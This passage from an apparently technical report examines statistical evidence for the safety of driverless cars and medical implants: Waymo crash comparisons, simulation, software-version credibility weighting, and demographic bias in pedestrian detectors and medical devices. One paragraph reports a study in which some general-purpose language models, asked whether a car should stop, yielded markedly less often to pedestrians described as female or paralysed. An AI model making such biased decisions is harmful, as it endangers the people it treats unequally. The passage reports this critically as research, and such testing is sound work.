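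Chance cannot explain differences this large. The 95% interval around the count of three serious crashes reaches only to about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than expected. Missing information is a slightly bigger worry. Waymo takes injury severity from the police report and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious crashes, the count would double, but the reduction would still be 90%.

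The reported serious-injury reduction has stayed fairly stable as the miles have grown. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 92% after 170 million miles, and in June Waymo (2026) reported 94% after 220 million. The mileage totals overlap, so the second figure is not independent confirmation of the first.

Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. In most of Waymo's, the other vehicle probably hit the Waymo car from behind. Teoh and colleagues found 15 two-vehicle crashes of this type that were serious enough to report to the police, and the Waymo car was in front in 13 of them. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference.

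A driverless car has limited ways to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver. It can also make such a crash more likely by braking hard unnecessarily, and crash totals do not separate the two cases.

### Building a human driver to compare with

Waymo has to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on its trips. It uses police crash records and estimates of the total distance people drive in the same counties, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's record counts every crash involving one of its vehicles, so 3.3 is the comparable figure, and using 1.9 would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

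Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. People crash more often per mile in dense city centres than in suburbs, and robotaxis spend much of their time in city centres. The adjusted benchmark is

Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i).

Without this step, Waymo's downtown miles would be compared with other drivers' suburban miles. But the result is sensitive to the step. Waymo's table now gives a San Francisco benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, down from 7.91 in an earlier edition. A likely reason is that the cars now do more of their driving in quieter parts of the area.

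NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo also divides the human rate for injury crashes by 0.68. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons are probably slightly biased against its cars. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. NHTSA changed the reporting rules in June 2025, partway through the record (Waymo, 2025), but the change mainly affected reports of minor damage.

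Waymo still cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because estimates of human mileage are annual averages. People crash more often per mile late at night. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so the comparison with recent models in an insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re is useful. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

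The benchmark covers all drivers, so it can show whether Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the driving they replace, but not whether they meet the UK's standard of a careful and competent driver. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody measures how many miles people drive while unimpaired and watching the road.

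An empty car lowers the injury figures even if it drives no better than a human. A human-driven car has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in the injury figures, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which airbags deployed also fell by 82%.

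### The insurers' study and the puzzle of Austin

Teoh and colleagues checked Waymo's safety by a different method. Companies with automated vehicles must send NHTSA a report on each crash, and until 2025 this included scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report. The researchers collected 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then excluded events on private property, events with a human at the wheel and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read the description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

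The researchers put 159 of the 736 crashes in the "yes" or "maybe" group, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% interval 60% to 75%). The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the automated vehicles. Their method also does not require an estimate of how many crashes people fail to report. Waymo supplied the mileage in both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

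The results differ widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher in the paper and 4% higher in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which rounds the same data differently. But Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes.

The number of crashes explains most of the contradiction. By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had driven only 555,000 miles in Austin without a human driver, and they had been in two crashes that counted:

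2 / 0.555 = 3.60 per million miles, against 3.48 for human drivers.

With one crash instead of two, the rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the result is consistent with Waymo's cars being far safer than human drivers in Austin or almost four times as dangerous. Waymo's later figures cover 21 million miles there, 38 times as many, and include 11 injury crashes, compared with 68 expected at the benchmark rate.

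The studies also count different things. Neither of the two crashes in the IIHS figure for Austin caused an injury, so Waymo's injury rate there was zero.

More test miles would not resolve the disagreement over how often human drivers have injury crashes in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the rate at about 1.3 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The under-reporting correction would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Geography probably explains much of the remaining gap, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's current injury-crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is below all of these figures. The evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how many fewer, which ranges from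 about half as many to a tenth as many, depending on the benchmark.

### Which types of crash are missing

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison of this kind. To include other companies, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied how likely each type of crash is once a crash has happened, which requires no mileage data. Jang compared 828 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. A language model read the company's description of each crash and assigned the crash to a federal category. The assigned category matched the structured fields of the same report in 74% of the cases Jang could check.

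Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, usually a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. In rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was behind only 12 times for every 100 times it was in front.

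These are shares, so they do not show that automated vehicles crash less. If a fleet had the same number of turning crashes as human drivers but three times as many of every other type, turning crashes would make up a smaller share of its total. Waymo's per-mile figures make that explanation unlikely for Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison. Outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to the other companies.

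Jang also found that the federal data can mislead. Counting any crash after which a vehicle needed towing makes crashes while reversing look ten times as common among automated vehicles. But fleet operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained. The crash descriptions also come from the companies. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model identified it as the striking vehicle from the company's description in only 7, so Jang relied on the recorded damage instead. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often crashes cause injury.

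### Simulated miles

Simulation can produce dangerous situations much faster than road driving can. In scenario testing, engineers write a list of situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked SUV at various distances and speeds, and check how the car responds. This is a good way to find faults and check that old ones have not returned. It does not give a crash rate, because the list does not reflect how often each situation occurs.

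*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator intended to estimate the rate as well. The simulator models vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians whose behaviour is based on recordings of real traffic. It then adds dangerous behaviours, each with a triggering condition and a probability. For instance, a driver may fail to brake when the vehicle ahead is within 20 metres and at least 5 metres per second slower.

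Waiting for such events at their natural frequency would take too long, so the simulator makes them more common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 real miles and leads to a crash one time in 100. The crash rate is then one per million miles. If the simulator produces a cut-in every 10 miles, a crash will occur about every 1,000 miles. Because cut-ins are 1,000 times too common, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, and the estimate is again one per million miles. Sun and colleagues estimate that this method reduces the distance needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

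In one study, researchers tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated runs and estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. They compared this with a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles and concluded that Autoware crashed about 2,000 times as often. The human figure appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles, which would exaggerate the ratio by a factor of nearly two, but the corrected ratio would still be more than 1,000. The simulator also made the test easier by giving Autoware the true positions of all objects and the state of the traffic lights, so the estimate covers only the planner and excludes perception errors.

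Simulation can find faults that are hard to foresee. In a separate run, a vehicle cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked hard to a complete stop. After the other vehicle drove away, the Autoware car started moving again very slowly, and the driver behind ran into it. Neither the hard stop nor the slow start would have caused a crash by itself.

It is harder to establish whether simulated rates match real ones. Sun and colleagues adjust the dangerous events in their simulation so that the overall accident rate agrees with real crash statistics. Because the match with human crash rates is built in, it is little evidence that the rate for an automated car is right. People may behave differently around a driverless car. A simulated camera may not reproduce low sun on a dirty lens, and the list of dangerous behaviour can include only what somebody thought of. Errors in the assumed frequency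 of an event also cause proportional errors in the estimate. If cars really cut in five times as often as the simulator assumes, the resulting crashes will be five times as frequent as estimated.

One way to check a simulator is to compare the crash rate it predicts for a fleet with the fleet's actual rate on the road. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison for Autoware. Waymo's record now contains enough injury crashes to make one possible, and a simulator that correctly predicted 15 intersection crashes and 88 front-to-rear ones would deserve some trust for those types. Deaths are too rare to check this way, so engineers would have to assume that a simulator that predicts common crashes correctly also predicts rare ones correctly.

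Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, putting its software in the place of one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because every crash in the sample began with a human mistake.

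### What the record leaves out

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. None of these places gets much snow, and Waymo leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo starts service later. Even in the five areas, a condition can be so rare that it barely affects the totals, so a fleet could handle flooded roads badly and still have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

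The record also does not apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles, but neither company published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. In 2026, federal regulators opened an investigation into Avride, which supplies automated cars for Uber in Dallas. The Dallas Observer reported that Avride's cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since the beginning of December, each time with a person on board to monitor the system. Without Avride's mileage, nobody can compare its crash rate with Waymo's, but the crashes are reason enough not to assume that all automated cars are about equally safe.

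Crash records also miss dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt no one. In May 2026, a driver in Dallas filmed a Waymo car running a red light at a busy intersection (FOX 4, *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*). Other drivers avoided it. Waymo said the signal had looked "heavily dimmed" from the car's lane (The Dallas Express, *Waymo self driving car red light violation caught on camera in Dallas*). Waymo cars' illegal passes of stopped school buses did not appear in the company's crash statistics either. If one such violation in 1,000 ends in a collision, a fleet may commit hundreds before a child is hurt, so regulators need counts of violations as well as crashes.

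### When old miles count for new software

The 3/n rule assumes that r stays the same for all n miles, but a software update can change r suddenly. Waymo combines all its releases in one total because separate totals would contain too few crashes for useful comparisons. The crash rate over its 271.3 million miles is therefore an average across many versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown.

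It isn't workable to restart the mile count after each software update, though that would be the strictest policy. Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would need well over a year without a death to reach 275 million, and its engineers would have replaced the software again by then. But counting every mile driven on earlier software in full would give the new version too much credit.

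Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes a compromise for insurers, who must set a price before a new version or a new city has much of a record. The estimate is a weighted average of the new record and the older ones. In a simplified form of the model, which Jang derives for cities and which can also be applied to versions, the weight on the new record is

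Z = mτ² / (mτ² + 1),

where m is the number of crashes so far and τ measures how much the rate usually varies from one version to the next. Before the new version has had any crashes to learn from, Z is zero and the estimate comes entirely from the old miles. Suppose there have been ten. If versions usually differ by about 10% (τ = 0.1), Z is 0.09 and the old miles still dominate. If they usually differ by about 50%, Z is 0.71. For whole cities, using 648 Waymo crashes, Jang found weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so each city's estimate depended more on the other cities than on its own record. Combining cities in this way also gave much better predictions than treating each one separately.

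The method works as long as the new version is the same sort of thing as the earlier ones. It learns τ from past releases, so a long run of harmless updates will make it slow to recognise a harmful one. The harm may also be concentrated in very few miles. Suppose an update leaves the car's behaviour unchanged on 99.9% of its miles, but on the rest it causes one injury crash per 1,000 miles. This adds

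0.001 × 0.001 = 1 injury crash per million miles,

which is more than the 0.67 that Waymo's cars have now. Old miles are good evidence about the unchanged part and no evidence about the rest.

Engineers therefore have to show which miles driven with the old software still count as evidence for the new version. They can run both versions on recordings of past drives and look for every moment when the decisions differ. The old miles can reasonably count where the decisions agree, if the roads and sensors are the same. Where the decisions differ, the recording is of limited use because the other drivers in it were reacting to what the old software did, so those cases need simulation, scenario tests and new miles.

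A gradual release limits the harm while the new miles accumulate. At 4 million miles a week and the present rate, Waymo's whole fleet has about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, the change would usually be noticeable within that time. A doubling in serious-injury crashes would take far longer to notice, since the record has only one such crash per 90 million miles.

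Waymo argues more broadly that the crash record from past miles helps validate its process for approving each release, and that a process that has repeatedly approved safe versions will probably do so again. This is reasonable for crashes. But the same process approved the release that led to the school-bus recall, and nothing in the earlier mileage indicated the problem.

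## Testing for bias between groups of people

A crash record that covers all road users can hide failures that mostly affect one group. Waymo's record includes only seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, far too few to split by age or skin tone. Researchers therefore look for bias in individual components, especially pedestrian detectors.

As a safety property, bias is a difference between groups in the miss rate, or in the rate of false treatment, that is large enough to change their risk. For a group A, the miss rate is

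MR(A) = missed / (missed + detected),

and the gap between groups A and B is

Δ = MR(A) − MR(B).

If a detector misses 4 of 100 children and 2 of 100 adults, the difference in miss rates, Δ, is 2 percentage points. Testers can't compare false-alarm rates between groups for a pedestrian detector, because a false detection involves no real person. For an implanted defibrillator, they can compare both miss rates and false-alarm rates, because every unneeded shock goes to a patient.

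Equal miss rates can still mean unequal harm. The harm a group can expect is roughly

encounters × miss rate × chance that a miss leads to a collision × severity of the injury.

People who walk to work encounter more cars than people who drive, and an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact. The miss rate may also leave out how late a detection comes. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. If a detector needs a person to be a certain number of pixels tall and first finds an adult at 50 metres, it will find a child two-thirds as tall at about 33 metres. Both count as detected, but the car in the crossing example needs 25 metres to stop, so its margin is 25 metres for the adult and only 8 metres, or half a second of driving, for the child.

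### Skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight ready-made detectors on BDD100K, a collection of street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They labelled 387 people as having lighter skin and 100 as having darker skin. They scored the detectors by average precision, where a detection is correct only if its box overlaps the true box by a required amount. With 75% overlap required, the detectors averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. With 50% required, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%.

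The detectors thus found the two groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A misplaced box can matter, since the crossing example allows an error of only 50 centimetres, but this is a different hazard from missing someone entirely. The gap remained when the researchers left out people who were partly hidden. But they warned that with only 100 darker-skinned people, a score could be wrong by 17 points, more than the 11-point gap. They estimated that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

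A larger study, the preprint *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), seemed to find a more serious problem, but two of the eight detectors it tested accounted for nearly all of it. On 8,311 images from four data sets, the detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned people and 31.1% of lighter-skinned people, a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 31 points for YOLOX and 28 for RetinaNet, and averaged 0.2 points across the other six.

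The revised version, published in a journal in 2025 as *Bias behind the Wheel*, no longer supports this result. It reports a skin-tone gap of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The older figure still appears elsewhere, for instance in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

The revised result covers only people who are easy to see, so it does not prove that detectors treat skin tones equally. Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues, who had labelled only people filling at least 10,000 pixels (roughly 150 pixels tall for a standing adult) because annotators disagreed too often about smaller figures. The network that Gauerhof and colleagues trained for the crossing example did worst on people 50 to 75 pixels tall, and neither skin-tone study can reveal a gap at that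 size.

The skin-tone labels are also uncertain. Wilson and colleagues divided people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to predict sunburn. *TrustSkin* (2025) describes the scale as biased towards lighter skin and unsuitable for fairness tests, and notes that lighting, the camera and the annotator all affect the labels.

### Children

The evidence about children is much more consistent. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 leading detectors it examined missed children more often than adults. In the final version of Li and colleagues' study, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The gap in the preprint was almost the same and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set.

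Better detectors did not remove the gap between adults and children. In the preprint, Cascade R-CNN missed 7.9% of adults and 30.8% of children, while the much weaker ALFNet missed 36.6% of adults and 53.5% of children. Cascade R-CNN had the larger gap, both in percentage points and as a ratio. It was still safer for children because it missed fewer of them, so a safety requirement should never be based on the gap alone.

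Li and colleagues attribute the difference largely to size, since both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. The gap still matters for safety, because a child who looks smaller than an adult may be just as close to the car. The explanation does affect the choice of remedy, however. More photographs of children will help if the training data contains too few, but they will not increase the number of pixels a distant child occupies in the camera image.

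Averages over all conditions can also hide a gap. In the preprint, detectors missed men and women almost equally often by day, but at night they missed 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men. The published version also reports that detectors missed women more often at night. Neither version identifies a cause, but clothing or recording location could contribute.

### Newer detectors, lidar and language models

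Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, with 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. They tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector released in 2025. They compared results by pose instead of by demographic group, and derived each pose automatically from labels marking the pedestrians' joints.

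At a common confidence setting, the detectors' average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as someone crossing in front of a car usually is, than for people seen from behind. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for an eye, ear or the nose. These gaps can lead to bias between groups, because a parked car that covers an adult's legs may cover most of a child. They are not bias between groups in themselves, since everyone is sometimes side-on or half hidden.

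With so many people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of effect size that does not depend on the number of people:

h = 2 arcsin √MR(A) − 2 arcsin √MR(B).

They highlight pose gaps with an effect size (Cohen's h) of at least 0.2. If a detector misses 4% of one group and 2% of another, it misses the first group twice as often, but h is only 0.12. Neither statistical significance nor a conventional effect size can therefore determine whether a gap is dangerous, so engineers have to judge that from the harm the gap could cause.

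Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, supplies its own light and so depends less on daylight than a camera. But smaller objects return fewer points. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a test of roadside lidar units, a bicycle 20 metres away returned about as many points as a car 40 metres away. By the same geometry, a child two-thirds as tall and two-thirds as wide as an adult should return about four-ninths as many points at the same distance. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FOMO-3D* that some methods for combining lidar with cameras assume the lidar has already found nearly every object, which is untrue of small or distant ones. Neither paper compares groups of people, so the lower point count for children is predicted from geometry, not measured.

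A car can also detect everyone equally well and still treat them differently. Studies of US drivers found that Black pedestrians waited about 30% longer than White pedestrians for a car to yield. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, examined whether general-purpose language models show similar preferences. They used an image-reading model to describe real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then checked the descriptions by hand, removed any mention of gender and kept 3,157. They added a personal characteristic to each description and asked each language model they were testing whether the car should stop.

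Qwen-3, a model with 8 billion parameters, chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the description gave no gender, but in 61% when the pedestrian was female. It stopped for 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, stopped almost every time, and its few significant differences were as small as half a point. Some models may have inferred from the word "paralysed" that the person would not step into the road, so that result could partly reflect this inference instead of prejudice. The models were general ones answering a yes-or-no question, not driving systems. The experiment is a good reason to test decisions as well as detections in cars that use such models, but it does not estimate how often a robotaxi fails to yield.

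The detector studies have a similar limit. They tested publicly available networks on single images, while a production car tracks people across frames and usually combines several sensors. Tracking and additional sensors could shrink a detection gap between groups, or leave it intact if the same person goes undetected for long.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the true miss rates are 2% for one group and 4% for another. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of people they need in each group is

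n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, n is about 1,140.

That covers one comparison. With three age bands, two sexes, three skin-tone bands and four lighting conditions, there are

3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72

cells, which require about 82,000 labelled people. If testers compare each of 71 cells with the remaining one, they should also expect three or four false alarms even if the detector has no bias. Guarding against these with a stricter threshold raises the total to about 187,000. Smaller gaps cost far more, since distinguishing 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 people per cell.

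The numbers refer to different people, not to images. Thirty consecutive frames of one pedestrian contain little more information than a single frame if the detector tends to miss the person in all of them or none. If the correlation between misses is 0.8, the thirty frames are worth

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent observations.

Existing data sets fall far short of this. Li and colleagues had age labels for 20,115 people, but only 591 were children, and only 71 of those appeared in night-time images. Filling the six night-time cells for children would take 6,840 children. Finding that many at the same rate would mean searching about 800,000 images, even if the children were evenly divided by sex and skin tone.

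Testers can reduce the number of people they need by fitting a statistical model that assumes the effects of age, sex and lighting add up. This works if the assumption is right, but it would miss a problem that occurs only in one combination, such as women at night. A more practical plan is to use the hazard analysis to choose the combinations most likely to cause harm, and to include enough people in each of those.

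### Medical devices

Devices that don't use machine learning can also be biased. A pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that measures blood oxygen, shines red and infrared light through the skin. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two in different proportions from oxygen-poor blood, so the device computes a ratio and converts it to an oxygen level using a curve its makers fitted to measurements from volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the calculation does not fully cancel its effect.

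In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with blood samples taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, which would reassure many clinicians, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. These figures are shares of the samples with reassuring readings, whereas a miss rate would be a share of all samples with low oxygen. The harm is similar, since a patient who needs oxygen may not get it. A learned component that used these readings as input would inherit the error, even if its developers had balanced their data carefully.

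Bias can also enter through trial enrolment. US guidance from 2013 let makers test an oximeter on as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin, and a 2025 draft proposed at least 150. In MADIT-II, a major defibrillator trial, 192 of the 1,232 patients were women, so the trial could estimate the average benefit well but had much less power to show whether women's results differed. Enrolment can also exclude the people for whom a device works worst. Before implanting a defibrillator under the skin, clinicians check whether the patient's heart signal suits its detector, and patients who fail the check are never included in the device's record.

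Brain implants usually have even smaller trials. The main trial of the epilepsy stimulator that US regulators approved in 2013 had 191 participants. If they were split evenly between two groups and the detector worked poorly for 2% of one group, it would have to work poorly for about 12% of the other before the trial could reliably reveal a difference. Each participant may have hundreds of seizures, but many seizures from one person, like many frames of one pedestrian, cannot substitute for more participants.

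Labels can introduce bias even when the sensors and enrolment are sound. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of a patient's treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A seizure detector could acquire a similar fault if developers used patients' own reports as labels, because people who live alone or have seizures in their sleep report fewer of their seizures.

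### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to collect more data from the group on which the model does worse, but privacy can make that data hard to get. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), a study of how automated vehicles could recognise wheelchair types, removed 116 images of children while checking pictures from the web. This may have been right for the children's privacy, but it leaves less evidence about children who use wheelchairs. Balancing the data may also not be enough. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) cites image-classification studies in which networks did worse on women and darker-skinned people no matter how the researchers balanced the data.

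Extra training can narrow one gap in a detector's miss rate while widening another, so a team that tracks only the first gap would report an improvement. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a small YOLOv12 detector further on pedestrian images. Hiding the left ankle raised the detector's miss rate by 32.7 percentage points before this training and by 20.9 points after it. But at the same confidence setting, the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%, and the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

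Reweighting needs no new images. During training, engineers make each error on the disadvantaged group count more. Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight on darker-skinned people, and the strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for them and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, leaving a gap of 5 points. However, Yang and colleagues note that rebalancing rare types of object often makes detectors worse at common ones, because the network still learns from the same few examples.

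Another sensor can supply information that the camera lacks. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) presents a detector designed to find children and adolescents in poor conditions using thermal cameras, which sense body heat. Thermal cameras work in the dark, but warm surroundings reduce the contrast between a person and the background. These cameras also add cost and another network to verify. An implant may have no room or power for a second sensor.

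Using a different threshold for each group is the easiest change to make in software. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score and reports those above a threshold, so it would detect more children if their threshold were lower. But the car would have to recognise a child before it could apply the lower threshold. Engineers can instead lower the threshold for all small figures, or near schools, and accept more needless braking in those cases.

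In medicine the device's user is known, so group-specific thresholds are more practical. For example, cardiac resynchronisation devices make the two sides of a weak heart beat together, and clinicians choose patients for them partly by how long the electrical signal takes to cross the heart's main chambers. In 2014 US Food and Drug Administration researchers pooled three trials with 4,076 patients, 22% of them women. Among patients with one type of conduction fault and a signal lasting 130 to 149 milliseconds, the device cut heart failure or death by 76% in women and had no clear benefit in men. A single cut-off at 150 milliseconds would deny those women an effective treatment.

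Thresholds based on race are harder to defend, because race is a poor predictor of an individual's skin tone or physiology. Setting an implant's detector from the patient's own recordings avoids grouping patients, but it takes clinic time, and the recordings may not include a rare event such as a lethal rhythm.

### "Free from bias"

No test can show that a system is free from bias, because there are always more groups, combinations of groups and conditions to examine. For example, a pedestrian detector could be equally accurate for men and women and still miss people who use walking frames.

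A common mistake is to treat the absence of a significant difference as proof that two groups have equal error rates. Suppose a detector misses 2 of 100 people in one group and 4 of 100 in another. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7 points, so the second group's true miss rate could be almost 7 points higher.

Engineers can support a narrower claim, that no difference above d exists between the groups tested, by choosing d before the test and showing that the whole interval for Δ lies between −d and d. A test that is too small then fails instead of passing by default. If both groups have a true miss rate of 2% and d is 1 percentage point, the test needs about 4,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of success. Engineers must also state which software version, sensors and conditions the claim covers, since retraining could widen the difference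 again.

The choice of d is a safety decision. If a detector misses 2% of one group, a limit of 1 percentage point still allows it to miss 3% of another, which is 50% more. A detector that missed 40% of every group would also meet this limit, so the requirement also needs a maximum miss rate for each group.

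## Evidence for learned functions in implanted devices

Testers need a count of real events to check a maximum miss rate, but implants supply few such events. Testers also need to know which decisions a learned component makes, and product descriptions often leave this unclear.

### Where the learned part runs

Most learned functions in implant systems run outside the body, where power and memory are less limited. The table shows the usual arrangement for six types of implant, though individual devices differ.

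| Implant | How the implanted part decides | Learned function | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart monitor | Rules about irregular, slow or missing beats | A network that reviews the monitor's alerts | A company's server |
| Defibrillator | Limits on heart rate, duration and beat shape | Usually none | – |
| Responsive stimulator for epilepsy | Limits on a few simple measures of the brain signal | Usually none in detection | – |
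| Adaptive deep brain stimulator | One or two limits on the strength of a brain rhythm | Usually none | – |
| Cochlear implant | Follows the external sound processor | In some models, a classifier that recognises speech, noise or music | The sound processor, worn on the head |
| Brain-computer interface | Mostly records and transmits | A decoder that turns brain activity into cursor movements or words | An external computer |

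A clinician can set a threshold to suit a patient and read it later. If the device treats at the wrong moment, the clinician can compare the signal with the threshold to see why. The clinician cannot get such an explanation from a learned classifier's weights, so the case for using a classifier depends much more on tests.

Marketing often blurs this difference. Medtronic (2025) called the launch of its adaptive deep brain stimulator "the largest commercial launch of brain-computer interface technology ever". The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, describes a stimulator that has no learned decoder and instead compares one measured brain rhythm with thresholds that a clinician sets.

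The label "AI" can also mislead people about where the AI runs. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) calls one type of heart monitor "AI-enhanced", but the monitor's neural networks run on a server, and the implant itself still uses rules.

### A heart monitor and its filter

An insertable cardiac monitor is a recorder about a third the size of an AAA battery. Doctors place it under the skin of people with unexplained fainting or strokes. It gives no treatment, but its recordings can lead to a pacemaker or a blood thinner.

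The monitor records the heart's voltage at the skin-side electrodes, finds the tall spike of each heartbeat and measures the time between spikes. Irregular intervals suggest atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, while a long gap suggests that the heart has paused. The review *Atrial Fibrillation Burden* explains that if the monitor senses the spikes poorly, it can report pauses that never happened or misclassify another rhythm as fibrillation.

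Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI is a filter for these false alarms. The monitor sends each suspected episode to a server, where convolutional networks, a type often used for images and signals, label it either false or "true/indeterminate". Clinicians work from a log that omits the episodes labelled false. Developers trained the networks on more than a million heart recordings that experts had labelled.

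Some episodes bypass the networks, including those that coincide with symptoms, fibrillation that lasts more than an hour, and infrequent pauses (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026, *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity in Implantable Loop*). Simple rules thus limit the harm a wrong label can do, much as a runtime monitor does in a car.

Katapadi and colleagues report the results of two validation tests.

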